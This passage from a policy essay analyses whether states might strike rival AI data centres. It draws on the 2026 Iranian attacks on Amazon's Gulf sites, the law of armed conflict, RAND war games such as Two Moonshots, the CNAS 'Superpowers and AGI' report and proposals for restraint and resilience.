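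The United States and China fought each other in Korea and still disagree about many things, and China is autocratic. On this evidence, an American attack on a Chinese programme is more plausible than a Chinese attack on an American one. But almost none of the states in these cases had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the pattern may not hold between two nuclear powers.

*Attacking the Atom* (2011), by the same two researchers, found that the attacks had mixed results, with some modest delays to nuclear programmes. Too few attacks have taken place for statistics to settle whether they work. The sample is also biased in two ways. Governments tend to order a strike when they expect it to succeed, so past results probably overstate the chances of success against a better-protected programme. A list of attacks also leaves out any country that gave up its programme because it feared being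 bombed, so it understates what threats can do. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly point to this second bias, since they want the threat of an attack to make the attack unnecessary.

### The attack on Amazon's data centres

Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in March 2026 differed from the earlier strikes in that it hit finished commercial buildings and came a day into a war. Iran had already begun firing hundreds of drones and missiles at American bases and other targets in neighbouring states.

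On 1 March, objects hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. They started a fire, and firefighters cut off the power and the backup generators, according to the company's account in 404 Media. A drone also struck a second site in the Emirates, and a site in Bahrain went offline on 2 March after a drone came down nearby. Amazon first said that drones had caused the trouble nearly 36 hours after its first report of it, The Stack noted. The company reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

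Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres separate enough that one group can fail without the others. Many customers plan for the loss of one zone. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) explains that two of the three zones in the Emirates failed together, and that customers' usual backup arrangements failed too. According to a status notice from Amazon Web Services, the affected services included rented servers, file storage and databases. The ride-hailing app Careem, the data company Snowflake, three big Emirati banks and two payment companies reported outages. Some affected firms had no real business in the Middle East and had not known their work was running there.

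The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. On 30 April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Iran had hit the sites more than once by then, so not all of the damage dates from the first two days. In mid-September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

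Most customers, however, had restarted their systems in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon had urged them to move and helped them do it. The attack did not hurt the company much either. Its shares rose about 3 percent, and analysts expected customers to pay for backup in more places.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and accused Amazon of supporting the American military. The Iranian news agency Fars said the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. But nobody has shown publicly that the military used these data centres, or that the attack slowed any American operation. Just Security's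 *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, notes that the United States normally requires contractors to keep its data on American soil or on its own bases. Armed forces may still want to run AI close to the fighting, because sending data across the world takes time.

The episode shows how exposed commercial data centres are. They have fences and cameras to stop intruders, but their chillers and generators stand in the open, and a drone that hits those can shut down a building without touching the computers. The episode also shows that other governments may copy the tactic quickly. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran in response on 5 March.

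Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres is a much weaker guide to a peacetime strike on a frontier AI project. The United States was already bombing Iran, so Iran took little extra risk by hitting an American company. A state that bombed a laboratory in peacetime would be starting the conflict, and would suffer much more political harm than Iran did. Iran was also not trying to stop anyone from developing AI. A strike on a frontier project might disrupt the victim's work more, because Amazon's customers could move their programs to ordinary computers elsewhere, while a training run that needs hundreds of thousands of advanced chips could move to far fewer places.

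### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, armies may attack military objectives but not civilian objects. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Just Security applies this test to the Amazon sites. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough, because the particular building has to serve the armed forces now or be intended to do so later. A building that stores intelligence or runs military AI would qualify, but one that once trained a model the military now uses elsewhere would not. The military advantage of an attack must also be concrete, and an attacker who is in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Bombing a data centre to find out what it does, as Fars described, is therefore unlawful.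 The whole attack was also unlawful if the sites had no military use, but too little is public to tell whether they did.

The law is less clear when a data centre holds both military and civilian servers. In the American and Israeli view, the whole data centre is a military objective, and the attacker need not count the civilian servers inside as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count them, and must look for a narrower method, such as a cyberattack, if one is feasible. Under either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths, for example if a hospital lost its systems, but not the annoyance of people who cannot reach their bank accounts.

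Moffet and Travers read the law more strictly. They conclude that it generally prohibits attacks on data centres and that Iran's were probably war crimes. Because a missile cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, they think an attack may be indiscriminate even when some of the servers are military. They also stress that the same machines may support things such as water supplies, transport and patients' records. They are less sure about the bombing of the Tehran data centres, because so little is known about it, but think it also risked being unlawful.

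Their argument relies on a rule for cyberattacks, where an attacker could have chosen a more precise weapon, so it is weaker when a missile is the only means available. But the American and Israeli view also has a problem, since a single military customer could make a building full of civilian services a target. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, asks whether states now have to keep military and civilian computing physically separate, and Moffet and Travers argue that they do.

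These rules govern how states fight. The UN Charter separately governs whether a state may use force at all, and a peacetime strike on a foreign laboratory would have to satisfy both sets of rules. An attacker worried about superintelligence would find it hard to show that the laboratory is a military objective. A model still in training contributes nothing to military action yet, and what it might do later is mostly speculation unless the government has already planned a military use for it. The training run that frightens the attacker may therefore have stronger legal protection than routine military computing. The attacker would have a much better legal case if the same building also ran the army's targeting software.

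Owners of data centres hit in a war are unlikely to be compensated. In 1898, during its war with Spain, the American navy cut telegraph cables that belonged to a British company. A tribunal ruled in 1923 that the United States owed the company nothing, because the cables carried Spanish official messages and cutting them was a legitimate act of war. Abuwasel thinks claims against Iran would fail for the same reason.

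### What would survive a strike on an AI project

A finished AI model with a trillion parameters is a file of roughly two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so a company can keep copies in several countries. Developers save their progress regularly during a training run, so losing the data centre would not necessarily mean losing months of work. The code and research notes can be stored on other computers, and most of the researchers work in offices elsewhere.

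An attacker who wanted to destroy knowledge would have to target people, as Israel did when it killed Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Ynet that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". By know-how he meant the experience needed to make a bomb that works as intended. Some AI research also depends on experience of this kind, but the researchers would be civilians at private companies, and killing them would be a far graver act than destroying their machines.

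A strike would destroy the hardware, above all the scarce chips and the power equipment. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, much of it in infrastructure, yet half a year after the attack it still could not say when its Gulf services would be back. The war may be part of the reason, since it would make anyone slow to rebuild there.

Bombing in Iran destroyed the enrichment plants but probably not the uranium, which is compact enough to store in a tunnel. A strike on data centres would likewise be most effective before the dangerous model existed. After that, the attacker would have to destroy every copy of the model.

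How much delay a strike caused would depend on how far the victim had spread out its computers. As an invented example, suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and enough deliveries on order to double that in seven months, growing at a steady percentage rate. Assume also that the deliveries still arrive after a strike, that the company has somewhere to plug in the new machines, and that nobody attacks again. If the strike destroys 20 units, the company is back to 100 in just under two months. If everything is on a few big sites and the strike destroys 80 units, recovery takes about six months. This difference suggests why a company that fears sabotage would want spare sites, and why MAIM's supporters would rather it did not build them.

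### Can sabotage buy enough time?

Wildeford and Delaney think a delay like this is worth little. A company could rebuild, move its training to another site, or spread a run over many smaller data centres. It could also put its machines underground, or make progress through better algorithms that don't need one central site. They contrast this with nuclear retaliation, which is almost certain to devastate its target. A state may not dare to try sabotage if it is unsure whether it will work but fairly sure that the victim will be furious. Its rival can see this and may ignore the threat.

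Defenders of MAIM replied in comments under the article. One, writing as an author of the original proposal, expected fully automated AI research to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt it in that time. Another argued that the threat to a state comes from the gap between its own AI and its rival's, so sabotage only has to keep that gap small, and stealing a model would do this as well as breaking one. This commenter conceded that uncertainty about whether attacks would work makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence.

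A delay of a few months can matter a lot when the gap between rivals is small. A leader that is three months ahead and loses six is no longer ahead. The delay matters most if research is speeding up.

The nuclear cases support Wildeford and Delaney on what happens after a strike. Iraq hid its programme after 1981, and Iran shut out the inspectors after 2025. Something similar may already be starting with data centres. The Emirates were considering underground ones six months after the attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. MAIM's defenders propose threatening any large underground data centre while it is still under construction. That might work, but it would mean threatening force over a building site, and doing so more often as more countries built underground.

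A first act of sabotage therefore probably causes a longer delay than a second one would, because by then the victim will have moved, copied or buried whatever it can. The attacker needs a use for the months gained, as in the earlier model of a strike that only delays. It could negotiate, though the American assessment of Iran in July gives little reason to expect a bombed government to become more willing to compromise.

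### A strike that opened a wider war

Raiding a laboratory that only does research would give the attacker no advantage on the battlefield. The victim could still fight, and could sabotage the attacker's AI in return.

A raid might give the attacker a military advantage if it were the first move in a larger war. Disabling the kind of system that helped Americans pick targets in Iran would slow the opponent for as long as the outage lasted. Just Security accepts that damage to a data centre full of advanced chips could seriously disrupt military operations. In Fearon's terms, striking first would then improve the attacker's chance of winning, which would create the pressure to preempt that is missing from a peacetime standoff.

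The size of this advantage depends on whether the work can move. Egypt's pilots could not continue from somewhere else after they lost their aircraft in 1967, but most of Amazon's customers could. Running a model for one user also takes far fewer chips than training it, so an army could keep copies at several sites or on its own bases. According to Just Security, hitting one data centre would probably bring little military gain if the same data are stored in others.

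The attack of March 2026 is only weak evidence about what strikes on data centres can achieve. Nobody noticed an effect on American operations, but the American military may never have used the sites. A stronger enemy with better intelligence could attack the important data centres along with their power supplies and the cables between them. Seventeen submarine cables run through the Red Sea alone, according to Kahn. As UNIDIR warns, such an attacker might also have to hit data centres in neutral countries, which could bring more states into the war against it.

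Striking data centres first would probably bring little advantage at present, since armies could still fight, more slowly, without commercial AI. The advantage will grow if they come to depend on a few large sites. Some armed forces already keep their computing separate from civilian systems. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained data centres that can be moved to remote places. An army with several of these would give an enemy less reason to strike first and less excuse to bomb civilian data centres, such as those that banks rely on.

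## War games and expert assessments of attacks on AI programmes

No state has attacked a rival's frontier AI project to stop it. Iran hit Amazon's data centres during a war, but for other reasons. Researchers have therefore put officials and specialists into invented crises to see what they would advise, and analysts have tried to work out what leaders would have to believe before ordering an attack. This evidence is weaker than a record of real decisions, and most of it concerns only the American side.

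### Two Moonshots

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. Someone plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion. The players learn of a crisis, consider options that their staffs present and recommend one to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

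Players' recommendations depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do for whoever got it first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Players who put safety first would have given up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

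Players often suggested less dramatic steps, such as more investment and looser energy rules. Some saw a chance to give laboratories sensitive or even classified data. Players also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether an AGI would give its owner a lasting lead. None of the main findings that Predd and colleagues list concerns a military strike.

The players also had to decide how much of what they heard to believe, and they could check some of it. The $200 billion Chinese programme was smaller than the $220 billion that Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026, so its size was not necessarily a sign of a national emergency. At $44 billion a gigawatt, Epoch AI's estimate of the typical cost, the Chinese money would buy about four and a half gigawatts of computers, if China could get the chips. To have them running in a year, China would need to build at least nine sites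 at once, each as quickly as Colossus 2. A player who knew this would have had reason to doubt the deadline, unless the Chinese were counting on better methods rather than more computers.

In the first turn, China threatens to pull ahead, which gives the United States a motive for a preventive attack. In the second, the American company announces AGI, and China then has that motive. But every participant was advising the American president, so the exercise could explore how Americans might react to a Chinese lead but very little about how Beijing might react if it fell behind.

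### How much a war game can prove

Six runs are very few. If one AI crisis in ten would lead to an attack, and games reproduced this rate exactly, six runs would still pass without an attack 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ = 0.53). Even if the true rate were 39 percent, six runs would pass without an attack 5 percent of the time.

RAND has run many more exercises than this. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* counts hundreds, with players from government, industry, universities and other countries, but they cover different crises, so they are not hundreds of trials of the same decision. For instance, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times, and the players mainly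 needed to find out who was responsible. An American government in that position might retaliate against the wrong country, but it would not be deciding whether to stop a rival's research.

The people who run the games are fairly modest about them. Girven, a RAND researcher, describes the field as "still largely speculative" and presents the exercises as a way to rehearse decisions before anyone has to make them. That is a different aim from estimating how likely an attack is. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real ministers or more willing to try an idea just to see what happens.

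Older games suggest that such exercises can still be informative. In September 1964 senior American officials and officers played Sigma II, a Pentagon game about Vietnam in which bombing the North failed to end the war. Six months later the United States began a sustained bombing campaign, and it also failed to end the war. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied Pentagon games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, as real leaders have been. Those players all knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but nobody has a comparable memory of an attack on a frontier AI laboratory, so there is less reason to expect players and presidents to have the same inhibitions about one.

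Other games include a Chinese side. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. This gives some support to the view that rivals would try negotiation and theft as well as force, though it relies on what facilitators noticed and remembered.

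In *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, members of Congress defended the United States against Chinese cyberattacks. Each side placed tokens on possible targets and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans moved first and spread their tokens between traditional infrastructure and newer AI systems. The Chinese side then concentrated on the West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running.

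The rules explain part of this result. If a defender spreads 12 tokens evenly over four targets, an attacker who can see them needs only six tokens to win any one target. The rules do not explain why the attacker chose ports over AI. American troops and ammunition had to cross the Pacific in this crisis, so even three days' delay at a port could matter, whereas slowing an AI project would bring no comparable benefit that week. One move in one game is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that an attack on AI research would do little to help an army about to fight.

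### What leaders would have to believe

The RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash ask which beliefs would tempt a government to attack. They find the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military gains, and also expect the change to be rapid and the lead to last.

Growth determines how much stronger the rival would become. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 5 percent, the faster one is about 10 percent larger after five years, which no sensible government would fight over. If the faster one grows by 30 percent a year instead, it ends up more than three times as large as the other. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why leaders who see AI as another useful technology and leaders who expect explosive growth could reach opposite conclusions about whether the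 same data centre is worth fighting over.

Growth takes time to become military power, and a frightened state could use that time to negotiate or catch up. Direct military gains are more alarming, but Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies respond to each other's advantages, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could win easily. It also predicts that AGI would face the obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers difficult. If policymakers agreed, they would have less reason to rush or to keep their work secret.

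In the bargaining models, a rising state can compensate its rival during a slow shift in power but not during a sudden one. The speed of change also affects the quality of decisions. The players in Two Moonshots based their advice on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. A minister who thinks AGI will arrive on a particular day will see a deadline, even if a colleague with a looser definition expects several more years of competition.

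Recent experience weakens the final belief, that the lead would last, more than it weakens the others. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months, and a government that expected to catch up in half a year would gain little from starting a war. But if it thought automated research would soon make the gap unbridgeable, its past success at catching up would not reassure it.

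The four beliefs are related, since someone who expects AI to start improving itself quickly will probably also expect explosive growth, new weapons and a permanent lead. A leader who gave each belief an even chance and treated them as unrelated would therefore be misled into seeing only one chance in 16 that all were true. The chance that leaders come to hold all four is closer to the chance that they come to believe in an intelligence explosion, and a single dramatic announcement might change many minds at once.

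All this concerns what leaders believe, and Karl Mueller warns in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a false belief can also start a war. Two Moonshots illustrates how this might happen, since players who differed about AGI's value gave different advice about the same crisis. A government could believe in superintelligence for only a few frightened weeks, act on that belief, and discover later that the rival's model was ordinary.

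The former Pentagon official Mark Beall thinks such beliefs are already spreading. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he describes whispers in war colleges and military journals about strikes on AI, and louder calls from Silicon Valley. He considers talk of bombing data centres irresponsible and says it is taking hold in capitals around the world. He does not name the capitals, and the people discussing strikes may never come close to choosing them.

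### Could a country live with coming second?

A government would have less reason to attack if it expected to survive its rival's success. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will break the nuclear deterrence that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from all-out war. James Fearon expects deterrence to hold, which would mean the loser of a race to AGI could still prevent an invasion.

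An attacker using AI to find and destroy a country's hidden missile launchers would need a very high success rate to get all of them. If the country had 60 launchers and the attacker had a 98 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 60 would be 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent, and on average about one launcher would survive. For a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of more than 99.9 percent per launcher.

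The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the launchers would fail independently. If all 60 take orders through the same network, an AI that found one flaw in it might disable them all at once. The countermeasures Fearon suggests are meant to prevent this, and they are fairly cheap compared with a war. The defender can start adopting them today and has a reason to do so whether or not AGI is close.

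But nuclear weapons protect a country much better from invasion than from decline. In a paper for IAPS, Delaney considers whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if only the United States had superintelligence. Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party has lost power entirely or China is no longer a great power. Either could happen without an American invasion. The Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991 even though the country had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Chinese leaders who remember that may accept Fearon's argument and still not be reassured.

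Leaders may also fear a decisive strategic advantage even if experts tell them that countermeasures would work. If Rendall and colleagues are right that the danger of war is greatest during a visible intelligence explosion, leaders may start worrying only when little time is left to study Fearon's reasoning or to add decoys and backup communications. A country would do better to protect its nuclear forces now and tell its rivals that it has done so.

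Fearon has the stronger argument on the military question, because only the attacker has to succeed almost completely. But he cannot settle whether leaders would accept decades of weakness, which depends more on how harshly they expect the winner to treat them than on missiles.

### The CNAS report

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank with close ties to government, proposed that the US government prepare for the opposite case, in which China is about to win. The proposal appears in *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who was a national security aide in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would change the rivalry between the United States and China.

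Stokes argues against panic in much of the report. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim of Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. He also denies that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because its owner would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, which might not always work. He divides the future into four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may blur together if nobody can tell when AGI arrives.

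CNAS recommends rehearsing a crisis to find out when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, building better ways to track progress, and putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. The summary and the list of recommendations do not mention military strikes.

The argument over bombing comes from Stokes's more detailed discussion and his remarks at an online event in early September. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a lagging country could sabotage its rival's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." According to the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項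 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), Stokes said at the event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need before deciding on such extreme measures. He acknowledged that strikes could drag both countries into all-out war.

Some of the headlines blurred the difference between asking for a plan and recommending that anyone carry it out. A government that studied the idea calmly might well reject it. But the plan itself creates a danger, because an adversary who hears about it cannot be sure it won't be carried out.

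William Hartung, an arms analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, called the idea extremely reckless. He objected that the United States would risk war with another nuclear power over what a data centre might be used for. Attacking a data centre over its possible future use also raises difficulties under the law of armed conflict.

The angriest reply came from Hu Xijin, a retired editor of the state-run Global Times in Beijing. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) argued that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He proposed hitting American bases and data centres in Asia first, and also targets in the United States, perhaps with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. He wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said he hoped to prevent a war by making the Americans certain of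 retaliation.

Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and he noted that officials on both sides avoid such threats in public. His essay is still useful evidence of how a proposal for contingency planning can be read in Beijing. He took the work of one analyst, Stokes, as a sign of what a whole circle in Washington would do to keep its lead, and pointed out that Stokes might return to government. He also assumed that an American government would be most likely to strike if it expected China not to hit back. If Chinese officials think the same way, talk of limited strikes could lead them to threaten an unlimited response.

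A conventionally armed intercontinental missile would be a poor way to keep a war limited, because American officers watching it approach could not know whether its warhead was nuclear. They might have to decide within half an hour whether to launch nuclear weapons in reply, so a dispute over AI could become a nuclear crisis.

While this argument was going on, the two governments were planning talks on AI. Their leaders had discussed the subject in May and told their representatives to set up a channel, and 蕃新聞 cites a Reuters report that the governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety for mid-September. CNAS also supports such talks. But an American negotiator would have to explain why another part of the US government was choosing targets during discussions of shared risks.

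### Restraint and resilience

Researchers at RAND have proposed ways to make an attack less attractive. In an invented example, a government expects to lose 40 units of security and wealth if its rival succeeds. A strike has a 50 percent chance of preventing this but would lead to losses of 15, mainly from retaliation. The strike gains 0.5 × 40 − 15 = 5 on average, so a government that looked only at this sum would attack. The proposals could change its decision by lowering the loss it fears, lowering the strike's chance of success, or raising the losses from retaliation.

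Hu's threats are meant to raise the expected losses from a strike. If those losses rise above 20, the strike is no longer worthwhile. But such threats don't reduce the fear that led the government to consider a strike, and they can make the rival look more hostile.

Frelinger and Mueller mostly try to reduce the other two, the feared loss and the strike's chance of success. Their Rideout strategy would make the AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter whatever new military abilities AI gives an adversary. In the example, cutting either the feared loss from 40 to 24 or the strike's chance of success from 50 percent to 30 would turn the gain of 5 into a loss of 3. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, and to keep as many options as possible for afterwards. They do not try to win the race or slow it down.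 Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy.

Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying easy to sabotage. A country that spreads its computers over many sites makes an attack less likely to succeed, but Hendrycks and Khoja would worry that it was preparing for a bid for dominance. This worry applies less to measures that help a country live with a rival's AGI, such as backup communications for its nuclear forces, which protect it without helping it get ahead. Weapons designed to counter AI are harder to judge, because a rival may not believe that they are only for defence.

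A separate RAND report from October 2025 proposes reducing the fear through diplomacy. According to a RAND newsletter, it suggests that the United States reject the aim of absolute victory, accept the Communist Party's legitimacy, and declare jointly with China that each accepts the other's nuclear deterrent. It also recommends agreements to limit cyber competition. If Beijing believed these assurances, it would have less reason to think that losing the AI race would end the regime.

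Promises like these run into the commitment problem, since a country with superintelligence might change its mind. It could quickly withdraw a statement about the party's legitimacy. A promise to accept its rival's nuclear deterrent would be easier to believe, because the country could back it up by limiting missile defences, which take years to build and are partly visible.

Agreements on cyber restraint would also conflict with the proposals for sabotage. Stokes treats cyberattack as an option that might not bring large-scale retaliation, and it sits well below bombing on MAIM's escalation ladder. If the United States promised to stay out of Chinese networks, it would have to either give up much of this sabotage or exempt AI laboratories, which would leave Beijing's main fear in place. A narrower agreement not to hack nuclear command systems might be easier to combine with the CNAS and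 MAIM approaches, because neither requires attacks on those systems.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about restraint. It models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain by cooperating. In the model, cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth, but each chooses to sabotage the other. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0. Each side then does better by sabotaging, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0).

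This situation is harsher than the one Schelling described, in which two sides that trusted each other would both hold back. Here each side would sabotage even a rival it knew to be peaceful. The result depends on the saboteur losing little. If retaliation and lost trade reduce its payoff by 2 units, sabotage yields 2 against a peaceful rival and −1 against a hostile one, while holding back yields 3 and 0, so holding back is better in both cases. RAND's model also becomes less stable with AI-based "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or possible preemptive strikes. The effect of repetition is surprising, because players who will meet again can usually punish each other for cheating.

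CNAS and the RAND researchers disagree about bombing, but both doubt that AGI would automatically decide the rivalry. Like Stokes, the players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to understand frontier AI much better than it does. If China is about to succeed, Stokes wants the government ready to intervene or steal the technology, while Frelinger and Mueller want it ready to cope. Theft has an advantage over bombing at that stage because a strike cannot destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. Theft would also narrow the gap between the countries without killing anyone, although Stokes admits that American intelligence has not been organised to steal technology for decades.

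The RAND papers overlap in authorship, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. Mueller co-wrote *Striking First* and the Rideout strategy, and reviewed MAIM in Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. He also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, which RAND helped to commission. A small group of American specialists has produced much of this literature. Outsiders would learn more from Chinese war games on the same question, if there are any, than from another run of Two Moonshots.
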